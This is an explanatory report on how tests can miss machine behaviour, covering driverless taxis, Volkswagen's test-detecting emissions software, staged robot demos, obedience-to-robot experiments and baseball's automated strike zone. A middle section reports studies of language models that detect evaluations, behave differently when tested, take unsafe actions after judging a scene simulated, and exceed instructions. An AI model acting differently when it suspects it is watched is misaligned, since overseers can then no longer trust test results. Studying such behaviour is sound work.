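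Remote help can add to the delay because the cars share a pool of remote workers. In a hypothetical example, 20 workers each take half a minute to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, the cars send ten requests a minute and get quick replies. When the power fails, 400 cars send requests at once. The last car waits ten minutes, probably in a junction, even though every worker answers as fast as usual and every car follows its instructions.

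A track test with one car and one dead traffic light would not reveal this problem, however realistic the light was. The car would stop without hitting anything and might pass. A pilot with a dozen taxis might not reveal it either, because 20 remote workers could answer a dozen questions with little delay. The University of Michigan's simulated traffic test would also need changing, because it puts only one self-driving car among simulated human drivers. Testers would have to simulate hundreds of copies of the same car, switch off the traffic lights across a district and limit the number of remote workers. They would need to measure blocked streets as well as crashes, because stopped taxis can block streets while having very few crashes.

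### What a car does after an impact

Tests that only count crashes also miss what a car does after a crash. In October 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, then a Waymo competitor, dragged a pedestrian after its software misread an impact. A developer can reduce the number of impacts by improving how the car sees and brakes, but it takes a different test to show whether the car will stay still with a person underneath it.

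In the Michigan test, a simulated lap with a collision counts as one crash, whatever the car does afterward. A car that stops immediately and one that drives on over the victim would get the same score. To tell them apart, testers would have to keep the simulation running after the impact, or place a dummy under a real car where its sensors have a poor view. They would also have to test different kinds of impact, because the right response depends on what the car has hit. Pulling over may be safest after a scrape with another vehicle, but disastrous if someone is trapped under the car.

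What Cruise told regulators about the crash is a separate issue from how its software performed. If an operator reports the impact but leaves out what the car did next, regulators will count the crash correctly but miss the dangerous behaviour.

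## Machines that behave differently when they are being tested

The tests of driverless taxis missed some dangerous behaviour because nobody had set up the right situation. Even a test that sets up the right situation can mislead if the machine behaves differently because it is being tested. Sometimes this happens because the maker is cheating. It can also happen because engineers tuned the machine to a test they knew in advance, or because an AI model learned during training to respond to signs of a test. The best-known case of cheating involves diesel cars.

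### Volkswagen's laboratory results

American regulators measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a fixed schedule of speeds. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected these tests. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases.

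Software can detect a laboratory test because the driven wheels turn while the car stays still, nobody needs to steer, and the speeds match a published schedule. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) announced the accusation against Volkswagen in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. It covered model years 2009 to 2015, so the cars had been passing laboratory tests for years.

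Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy when they measured diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that gave them about $69,000 for the work (West Virginia University, 2019). They fitted three cars with portable equipment that sampled the exhaust, then drove them over five Californian routes, which included motorways, city streets and mountain roads (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They also put two of the cars through the official laboratory test. The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

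| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not reported | Within the limit, except about 10 times on mountain roads |

On these figures, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory, and the Passat 13 to 54 times as much. Some gap is normal, and Carder told WVU Today (2017) that he would not be surprised by a factor of three or four. Cold engines usually emit more NOx, but the researchers had warmed the engines up before each drive, so cold engines could not explain the gap either.

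More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software, because it turned the emissions controls fully on during every test. But the road measurements alone did not prove cheating, since a car without such software can also exceed the limit on a mountain if its controls work poorly on hills. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software after the university's results raised questions.

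### What a road test can miss

Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was amending the approval rules for new cars to include road tests (ICCT, 2014), which later became compulsory. In these tests, the car carries portable equipment, as it did in California. ICCT's own analysis of 15 diesel cars covered 97 trips and more than 6,400 kilometres.

Software that detects test rollers cannot help a manufacturer cheat in a road test, but a road test covers only some roads and times. On a long drive between California and Washington State, the Passat's emissions averaged six times the limit. They stayed within the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so the car would have passed a test limited to those stretches.

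A short drive can also miss things that happen at long intervals. The Passat burned off the soot in its filter about every 756 kilometres, and during each burn-off its exhaust contained 100 to 1,000 times as many particles. An 80-kilometre test would include the start of a burn-off only about one time in nine. Tests that start with a warm engine also miss the first few minutes of driving after a cold night.

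Engineers can also tune a machine to do well in a test that it cannot detect. If they adjust an engine to run cleanly at the speeds and accelerations in the official test schedule, it may pollute more at others. They may not intend to mislead anyone, because passing the test is part of their job. Similarly, if a developer keeps adjusting a robot until it can pick up the twelve cups used in a test, it may still fail to pick up a cup that wasn't in the test.

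Testers can distinguish a car tuned to certain speeds from one that detects the test by repeating the same driving on a road and on rollers. West Virginia University can reproduce a road route on its rollers and measure the exhaust with the same equipment, according to WVU Today. If the load and temperature match, a car tuned to certain speeds should emit about as much at those speeds on the road as on the rollers, while a car that detects the test may emit different amounts.

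### Robots on a stage

A staged demonstration is a milder way to mislead. The maker controls what the audience sees, but the robot does not detect that it is being tested. The simplest method is to film many attempts and publish the best. A robot that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰), so a single clip shows only that the robot can succeed.

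The maker can also rehearse one task on one table, or have a person control the robot remotely. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), written after an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, distinguishes teleoperation from autonomous control and from pre-programmed routines. An audience may not be able to tell which of the three it is watching.

At Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024, humanoid Optimus robots walked among the guests, talked to them and served drinks. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the audience, "Whatever you can think of, it will do." Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* reports that when a guest asked one robot whether someone was controlling it remotely, it replied, "Today, I am assisted by a human." The voice may well have been the operator's. Mezha (2024) noted that each robot had a different voice and answered almost immediately,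 with fitting gestures.

Four days after the event, Tesla had made no official statement about how the robots worked. According to ForkLog, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that people had operated some functions remotely. One guest said a Tesla engineer had told him that AI controlled the walking (Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'*). Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reports that Tesla responded to the controversy with a video promoting the robot's abilities.

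People almost certainly helped to operate the robots, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much. This matters because a drink served by remote control is reasonable evidence about the robot's hands and motors but almost none about its software. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had not advertised the remote control, and cites a Los Angeles Times report that a late request by Musk to include the robots may have led to it. A year later Musk described a video of Optimus practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated". Even if that is true, we still wouldn't know from it how often the robot had rehearsed the moves or how many takes Tesla filmed.

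Researchers can prevent most of this by deciding on the trials in advance. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), an evaluator ran two policies twice from each of the same ten starting positions, without knowing which policy was which. The evaluator had not helped to train either policy, and all 40 trials counted.

### AI models that detect a test

Language models now control some robots, including the agent that came first in *SO-101 Bench*. Such a model may learn what a test looks like and which answers score well without being programmed to, because its training data may include descriptions of tests and its developers use tests to improve it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

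Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a second AI model read this text and flag any statement that the task looks like a test. This gives only a lower bound, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude.

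| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned the test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen by about four fifths. But asking the model afterwards may itself prompt it to consider whether it was in a test.

Another method is to look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose internal values anyone can inspect. A simple formula applied to those values could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance in every model, but its scores barely matched what the models wrote about being tested. The formula may also have picked up differences in style, because benchmark questions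 rarely read like casual chat.

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it detected a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They used the symbol to check methods for examining the model's internals, and none of the methods they tried could reliably predict when the symbol would appear. So if a model rarely says it suspects a test, researchers cannot currently confirm by inspecting the model that it rarely suspects one.

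### Whether detecting a test changes behaviour

In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an experiment with OpenAI on whether a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behavior. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, the researchers inserted or removed statements about being tested in the model's reasoning, and this changed how often it took covert actions. But Donnelly and colleagues also cite an experiment in which similar edits barely changed the answers of several openly available models, and another in which the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models.

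A year later, mentions of being tested were common in a leading model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage in six settings. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort, the figure was 50.6%. Astra rarely misbehaved, but Apollo did not consider this substantial evidence that it would behave well elsewhere, because of these rates and the short testing period.

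OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so it might have behaved better only because it detected the test. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that evaluation awareness explains the difference, although Astra could have been aware of the test without its reasoning showing it.

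A model that thinks it is being tested can also behave worse. OpenAI warns that a model may act carelessly because it mistakes its surroundings for a toy environment. The UK AI Security Institute cites earlier security incidents in which models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their instructions. The equivalent mistake for a robot would be to treat a real kitchen as a simulation.

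### The evidence from robots

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) comes closest to measuring this in robots. It gives six AI models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contain a hazard. One instruction, for example, is to put a knife away when the only free space is a child's toy box. Some versions ask for advice in a chat, while others have the model control a simulated arm step by step. Across all six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm.

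In early versions, models often suspected a test when the hazard came first. Alt therefore put one or two ordinary tasks before each hazard. In the final version, the models' visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of step-by-step episodes.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. A mixture of easy and hard settings could produce this difference even if suspicion had no effect, because suspicion was more common overall when models gave a single answer, and DeepSeek was much safer in chat (2% unsafe) than with the arm (80%). Alt found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, DeepSeek identified a simulated test in its reasoning, guessed that the testers wanted the dangerous action, and went ahead with it.

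In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave AI models harmful or dangerous instructions, first as text requests and then as tasks for a two-armed robot. In simulation, the refusal rate fell from 73% for text to 19% when the models controlled the position of the robot's grippers. Six models controlled the physical robot's grippers in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials.

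The models refused about equally often in simulation and on the real robot, and the three that also controlled the robot's individual joints refused more often on the real one (41% against 31%). If the models had been more cautious whenever a scene looked artificial, they should have refused more often in simulation. But the real scenes, such as a doll beside a knife on a laboratory table, may also have looked like tests. Sun and colleagues warn that evaluation awareness could have raised the models' refusal rates, but they did not measure it.

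No published experiment appears to have shown a physical robot behaving differently because its AI model had detected a test. To show this, researchers would have to present the same robot with the same hazard with and without signs of a test, assigning the signs to trials at random. The trials without signs would need to look like an ordinary day in a kitchen or workshop, where a real hazard could hurt someone. Researchers could make some of these trials safe by filling a bleach bottle with water, as long as the robot could not detect the substitution.

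## Experiments on whether people obey robots

An evacuation robot's directions can help or harm people only if people follow them. For more than a decade, researchers have staged situations in which a robot gives directions, then counted how many people complied. In some of these experiments nearly everyone followed the robot, while in others fewer than half did.

### A guide robot in a smoky hallway

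*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, published in 2016 by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports the best-known experiment. People overtrust a robot when they underestimate how likely it is to fail or how much harm a failure would do. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the set-up. The team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the purpose of the study. Each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, then filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

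While the volunteers were reading, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could instead leave through the doorway they had entered, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it go wrong. The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller follow-ups. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, during the emergency, it directed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three used the marked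 exit. So 11 of the 16 people in the follow-ups followed it. According to Georgia Tech, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) recount in *Piggybacking Robots* that several participants said the robot's sign, which lit up during the evacuation, had made it seem more legitimate. The Georgia Tech team suspected that the robot had become an "authority figure" to people under time pressure.

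A group of 13 who all follow is too small to rule out a refusal rate of up to 21% among similar people. In a larger, later experiment from the same line of research, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during what their 112 subjects thought was a different robot study. The robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95.28% followed. That percentage fits 101 people out of 106, so the team probably excluded a few. Georgia Tech notes that people sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and leave by a more familiar entrance. The robot may therefore have changed where people went, but showing whether it did, and by how much, would require a comparison group with no robot.

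The Georgia Tech team had expected people to ignore a robot that had already made mistakes. In one of its simulation studies, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people found their way through a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot as a guide. According to Georgia Tech, people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust such a robot. In the smoky hallway, however, people followed the faulty robot.

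Timing may explain part of the difference. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, a robot that had made a mistake regained trust if it apologized or promised to do better when it next asked people to follow it, but not if it did so right after the mistake. The lit sign in the hallway also appeared just as people had to decide.

### Eighty minutes of renaming files

People obeyed a robot less often than they obeyed a man when told to continue a boring job. *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) adapted a 1960s experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. At the University of Manitoba, volunteers instead changed file extensions, in batches that grew from ten files to 5,000. The experimenter was either a 27-year-old man in a lab coat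 or a knee-high humanoid robot with a high-pitched voice, according to Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It*.

The researchers told volunteers beforehand that they could quit at any time. When a volunteer wanted to stop, the man or robot in charge urged them to continue. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that a session ended when the volunteer had worked for 80 minutes or had objected five times. With the man in charge, 86% of volunteers worked the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the robot.

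Volunteers protested significantly more when a robot gave them instructions than when a man did, according to *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), which reviews earlier research on obedience. They argued with the robot, proposed compromises and reminded it that they were free to leave, but many then carried on (World Economic Forum, *Can robots be managers, too?*, 2014). Some thought the robot might be broken but still did as it asked.

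The Manitoba group later tested other machines. In 2025, a team at SWPS University in Poland used a similar task with Pepper, a humanoid robot built to interact with people.

| Who gave the orders | Obeyed to the end |
|---|---|
| Manitoba: person | 86% |
| Manitoba: small humanoid robot | 46% |
| Manitoba: disc-shaped robot | 38% |
| Manitoba: computer server with lights and sounds | 50% |
| SWPS: person | 75% |
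| SWPS: Pepper | 63% |

In *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (2016), part of the Manitoba series, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues found no effect on obedience from the robot's body or from whether people thought it was acting on its own. They suggest that the robot's perceived authority may matter more.

Obedience to a person and to a robot differed by 40 percentage points in Manitoba but only 12 in Poland. For an 80% chance of detecting a 40-point difference, a study needs about 18 people per group, compared with about 230 for a 12-point difference. In a smaller study, a 12-point difference could easily be due to chance.

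The Polish volunteers' output differed more between the human and robot supervisors than their obedience did, so an employer who checked only whether staff stayed at their desks would miss most of the robot's disadvantage. SWPS University's *When Robot Becomes Boss* reports that people renamed an average of 355 files for the human and 224 for Pepper, or 37% fewer. They averaged 23 seconds per file for the human and 82 for Pepper. Renaming 224 files at 82 seconds each would take more than five hours, so a few people who almost stopped working probably raised Pepper's average time.

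Two experiments also found that people persisted longer for a human coach than for a robot. They measured how long people kept practising a difficult image-recognition task after first asking to stop. Civilians continued for 21.5 minutes on average when a person urged them on, but for less than ten when a robot did. Military cadets, who are used to a chain of command, continued for about 28 minutes with a human coach and no more than 11 with a robot.

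But a robot sometimes has as much authority as a person. When members of the Polish team repeated Milgram's experiment, 90% of participants went up to the strongest shock, whether a person or a robot gave the orders. In a pilot experiment at the Norwegian university NTNU, Pepper got people to put extra effort into a difficult task. Norwegian SciTech News (2026) says that such robots can motivate students better than a human teacher in some contexts. The pilot does not contradict the Polish team's result on boring work, because encouraging someone who wants to solve a problem differs from keeping a bored person working.

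### Pepper in charge and Pepper assisting

Giving a robot more authority can make it less persuasive. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), at the University of Toronto, had 32 people aged 18 to 41 do memory and attention tasks while a robot, Pepper, tried to change their answers. For half of them, chosen at random, Pepper ran the experiment and controlled rewards and penalties. Saunderson told Popular Science (*Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*) that he "wasn't even in the room". For the other half, a person was in charge and Pepper assisted. Pepper persuaded people more often as an assistant.

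Saunderson and Nejat suggest this may be because participants did not consider the robot a legitimate authority, found it domineering or felt that it threatened their autonomy. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* adds that men may be more defiant than women towards an authoritative robot. With only 16 people in each group, any difference between men and women is very uncertain.

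The comparison also changed two things at once. When Pepper lost its authority, a human experimenter took charge, so people may have trusted Pepper as an assistant because they trusted the person it was assisting. Separating the two explanations would require a third group in which neither Pepper nor a person was in charge.

### Why one robot had more followers than another

These experiments required very different things of people. In the smoke experiment, volunteers needed to know which way was safe, and a robot labelled as an emergency guide might know. Following it required little of them. In the Manitoba experiment, volunteers could judge for themselves whether renaming files was worthwhile, and obeying the robot took up to 80 minutes. In the Toronto experiment, people already had their own answers when the robot suggested different ones.

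The researchers also counted obedience differently. An evacuee makes one decision within seconds, whereas someone renaming files has many chances to stop. A test with many chances to refuse will show less obedience than a test with one, even if the people are equally compliant. Suppose that people follow any single instruction 95% of the time, about the rate that Nayyar and colleagues found, and that each decision is independent. The chance of following 15 instructions in a row is then 0.95^15, or 46%. The match with the robot's result in Manitoba is a coincidence, because the task there did not consist of 15 separate instructions and people could object several times before the session ended.

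This can't explain why the man in the lab coat kept 86% of people working on the same task. The robot kept a smaller share working, which suggests that people are less willing to obey a robot's command than a person's, even if they readily follow a robot that seems to have useful information. The 2025 review of obedience research also cites an experiment by Jois and Wagner, in which people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot and perhaps did not accept its right to punish. These results are probably more relevant to a robot traffic officer than the evacuations are, because drivers can see the road for themselves.

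How much people think is at stake may also affect whether they obey a robot, but the evidence conflicts. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), a study of group decisions with robots, cites earlier work in which people followed a robot's advice mainly when they thought little depended on it. In the staged fires, people followed the robot even though they thought the stakes were high. However, they had little time to think, and no one else offered different advice.

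### Trust borrowed from the experimenter

Volunteers in a university study know that researchers are responsible for what happens. A student in a smoky hallway may follow a robot because she assumes the university would not let it lead her into a fire. If so, people would obey robots less in public than in experiments, unless they trusted the robots' operators as much as volunteers trust the university.

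Cormier and colleagues themselves suggested that volunteers may have transferred the robot's authority to a person. The researchers had told the volunteers they were helping the engineering department test a new robot, so someone who quit might have felt they were letting the engineers down.

In another study, an experimenter told 106 people to switch a robot off at the end of a joint task, and the robot then asked them not to. Most people followed the experimenter's instruction. Only 33% left the robot on, although they would have lost nothing by doing so.

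The experimenter's recommendation doesn't fully explain the Georgia Tech result, though, because some volunteers followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it had broken down. They may still have assumed that the building was safe, or that a robot with a faulty motor could point to the right exit.

*A Matter of Height* (2025) describes one way to weaken the experimenter's influence. After participants finish a computer task, the researchers tell them the experiment is over. While they wait for their course credits, a short or a tall robot comes in with a tablet and asks them to volunteer for a 300-question questionnaire. The researchers count how many questions each person agrees to answer. The participants no longer have any obligation to the experimenter, but they are still in a laboratory, and some may guess that the robot is part of the study.

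### Robots at university doors

Booth and colleagues went further by not recruiting anyone in advance. In March 2016 they placed a small wheeled robot outside two Harvard dormitories whose doors open only with a swipe card. A hidden operator had it ask people at the door to let it in. For some people, the robot carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery for Robot Grub, an invented company.

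In another field experiment, a large two-armed robot stood in front of an exit of a building open to the public and told people to use another door 30 metres away. The researchers had not recruited or briefed anyone beforehand either, because they did not want their involvement to make people obey the robot. The table compares both experiments with the hallway trial at Union College.

| What the robot asked | People asked | Complied |
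|---|---|---|
| Press a number on a keypad | 1,658 passers-by | 6.5% |
| Let a plain robot into a dormitory | 16 individuals | 19% |
| Let a plain robot into a dormitory | 14 groups | 71% |
| Let in a robot delivering cookies | 21 individuals | 76% |
| Use another exit (robot speaks and holds a sign) | 37 people | 78% |
| Use another exit (robot speaks and moves its arms) | 48 people | 60% |

People who have not agreed to join a study can therefore be very compliant, which is evidence against the idea that robots get all their authority from experimenters. But compliance rates vary so much that a laboratory figure is of little use unless the request and the circumstances match. At the dormitory, 19% of individuals let the robot in when it simply asked, and 76% did when it carried a box of cookies and gave a short explanation. The cookies and explanation seemed to give the robot a legitimate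 reason to enter, much as the lit sign seemed to give the evacuation robot a reason to direct people.

Booth and colleagues count every successful entry by the robot as overtrust. The students had good reason to be careful, because signs on the doors warned against letting strangers in, and less than a week before the study they had received an email about thieves who followed residents inside. But people may be just as careless with human strangers. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 report in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The experiment did not have a human ask to be let in at the same dormitory doors, so it cannot show that people trust robots more than they trust human strangers.

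Eight people told the researchers they had thought the robot might be a bomb, and seven of them let it in anyway. Booth and colleagues define overtrust as a belief that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk, so these seven complied without overtrusting. This is a reason not to treat compliance as a measure of trust.

The exit experiment has a similar gap, because a paper sign reading "exit closed" might have sent just as many people to the other door. It also doesn't support the idea that people are more likely to obey a more forceful robot. When the robot raised its arms at people who kept approaching, a smaller share complied than when it only spoke and held its sign. But chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 13, and the arm-raising robot had no sign, so raising the arms may not have caused the drop. On average, people who obeyed did not find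 the robot more aggressive than people who refused did.

### First encounters and later ones

Even the field experiments mostly involved young people at universities, and the dormitory participants had a mean age of 21.4. Age may matter, since *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* cites evidence that younger participants conform more to robots. After the evacuation study, the Georgia Tech team said it hoped to learn whether trust varied with education and other characteristics.

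Almost all of these people were also meeting the robot for the first time. At Harvard, the researchers excluded students who came back with friends to see it. People who share a building with a robot for a year will lose interest in it and learn how often it is wrong. In the Georgia Tech simulations, people stopped trusting the robot after it made mistakes. That result did not predict what happened in the first staged fire, but it may better predict what office workers do after several false alarms.

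People risked very little by refusing in most of these experiments. A Manitoba volunteer who quit risked an awkward moment, whereas a driver who ignores a police robot may risk a fine. Obeying was also easy in the exit experiment, where people had to walk 30 metres. The researchers proposed testing longer detours to find out how much inconvenience people would accept from a robot.

After the 2016 experiment, co-author Alan Wagner said that a more important question might be how to stop people from trusting rescue robots too much. Robinette suggested that robots should signal when people shouldn't trust them. For that to work, a robot would have to detect its own errors, and a robot that leads people to a blocked room may not detect that the room is blocked.

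Staging more fires to test such warnings is difficult. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), which builds on the Georgia Tech work, calls in-person evacuation experiments "daunting" and proposes virtual reality instead. Researchers could then test more people and more kinds of robot error without using smoke. But the earlier simulations were wrong about faulty robots, so researchers would first need to check that people respond in virtual reality as they did in the hallway.

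*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust and legal and ethical concerns as reasons not to give robots any authoritative role in emergencies. It favours robots that keep out of the way of escaping people. Testers of such a robot would still have to check that a crowd can get past it, but they would not have to predict whether the crowd will obey it.

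## Baseball's automated strike zone: a judging role tested in stages

Since March 2026, Major League Baseball (MLB), the top American league, has used a set of cameras called the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS) to make the final call on disputed pitches. Players have to accept its calls, whereas people in most of the obedience experiments could ignore the robot. MLB had already tested the system in real games for years and published results, so we can compare those tests with a full season of use.

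### What the umpire decides

In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball to a catcher, and a batter standing between them tries to hit it. If the batter doesn't swing, an umpire behind the catcher judges whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above a slab called home plate. The pitch is a strike if it did and a ball otherwise. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

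ABS makes the same judgement with twelve cameras that track each pitch. MLB (2025) defines the zone as a flat rectangle, 17 inches wide, above the middle of home plate. It runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height (19.4 to 38.5 inches for a six-foot player). The pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle. According to Newsday, testers measure players without shoes between 10 a.m. and noon, because people get shorter during the day.

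ABS is a fixed automated judge rather than a mobile robot, although newspapers call it a "robot umpire". It only determines whether a pitch is a ball or a strike, and a human umpire announces the result. Because it doesn't have to steer around people or be audible in a crowd, it avoids many of the problems that delivery and service robots have.

The cameras still have an error of around one-sixth of an inch, according to *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System* (2026). The catcher J.T. Realmuto says in KSL's review of the season that umpires dislike being overruled by less than a tenth of an inch. A gap that small is within the cameras' margin of error, so the machine may be wrong, but its call stands because the league has agreed to accept it.

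### From the minor leagues to spring training

MLB first tested ABS in leagues where less was at stake. In 2019, ABS called every pitch in the independent Atlantic League. The Florida State League, a low-level minor league, adopted ABS in 2021 and in 2022 tried a version in which players use ABS to challenge the umpire's calls. Triple-A, the level just below the majors, had ABS in some ballparks in 2022 and in all of them from 2023.

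MLB changed the zone's height limits several times during the Triple-A trials, and Michigan Public (2025) reports that the league lowered the zone after feedback from players. In spring 2025, major-league players used the appeal version in 288 preseason games.

### Calling every pitch or hearing appeals

With full automation, the machine calls every pitch and the umpire relays its calls. In the version MLB chose, the umpire calls every pitch, and only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call. To challenge, the player taps his cap or helmet within about two seconds, without help from coaches or teammates. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one whenever the machine's call matches the umpire's. The scoreboard shows the result, and a challenge takes about 15 seconds in all.

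Full automation would correct more mistakes. Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) asks why MLB doesn't avoid human error by letting ABS make every ball-strike call, and points out that tennis has given up its appeal system. MLB commissioner Rob Manfred called the players' strong preference for challenges a key factor in the decision. In a 2023 survey of Triple-A players and coaches, 60% preferred challenges, 24% human umpires alone and 16% full automation.

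Players had practical reasons for this. Games with full automation were slower and had more walks. Full automation also removes the value of "framing", a catcher's skill at receiving a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. Framing still matters under the challenge system because players let most calls stand. Triple-A players contested only about 3% of the calls they could have challenged in 2025, according to *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026).

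MLB also surveyed fans during spring training, and 69% preferred human umpires with a challenge system over human umpires alone. The published question offered only those two options, so the result does not show how many fans would have preferred full automation.

### The tests beside the 2026 season

| | Triple-A, 2025 | Spring training, 2025 | MLB season, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 9,432 | about 1,180 | 10,557 |
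| Challenges per game | – | 4.1 | 4.35 |
| Calls overturned | about 50% | 52% | 54% |
| Batters' success rate | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Catchers and pitchers combined | nearly 55% | 54% | about 58% |
| Catchers only | not recorded | 56% | 59% |
| Pitchers only | not recorded | 41% | 40% |

The season's combined figure for catchers and pitchers comes from counts in the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026). The fielding side did better than batters in both tests, as it did during the season. Catchers see the pitch from almost the same position as the umpire, while batters see it from the side. Pitchers are more than 50 feet away and often still moving.

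Spring training predicted the season's success rates better than Triple-A did, although Triple-A had eight times as many challenges. Chance could have moved the overall spring rate of 52% by about three percentage points in either direction, so it is compatible with the season's 54%. But chance cannot explain the four-point gap between Triple-A and the majors. Triple-A has mostly different players and umpires, and *There's loads of ABS data from last season* warned before the season that the results would not carry over exactly.

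Triple-A was a better guide than spring training to when players would challenge. A game normally has nine innings, and an unused challenge is worthless once the game ends. In Triple-A, the challenge rate rose from 2.1% in the first inning to nearly 5% in the ninth. In spring training it fell slightly, from 2.8% in the first three innings to 2.4% in the ninth, which MLB attributed to veterans playing mostly the early innings of practice games. In the 2026 season, players challenged more often in the ninth inning than in any other. They won only 40% of those challenges, compared with 61% in the first three innings.

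Each test predicted best where it resembled the major-league season. Spring training had major-league players and umpires, but the games didn't count, while Triple-A had competitive games but different players and umpires.

Small samples were less reliable. The close match for pitchers is partly luck, because they made only 182 challenges all season, and chance could have put their success rate anywhere from about 33% to 47%. Freddy Fermin, a San Diego catcher, won his first four challenges in spring 2026 but only about 48% during the season. Four straight wins rule out only failure rates above 53%, so they were consistent with his season failure rate of about 52%.

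### Why 54% is not the umpires' error rate

Players challenge calls they think are wrong, so those calls are not a fair sample of an umpire's work. Three weeks into the season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* found that players had challenged 2.6% of ball-and-strike calls and won 54% of those challenges. The machine had therefore changed about 1.4% of all ball-and-strike calls (0.026 × 0.54).

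The umpires' error rate is higher than 1.4%, because players leave many mistakes unchallenged. UmpScorecards, a website that grades umpires, estimates that they get about 94% of pitches right. On the April figures, an umpire makes about 158 calls a game, so at that accuracy nine or ten would be wrong, and challenges would correct about two. MLB's tracking data for 2024, reported by theScore, suggests even more mistakes, with umpires calling balls on 10.9% of pitches inside the zone and strikes on 6.3% of those outside it.

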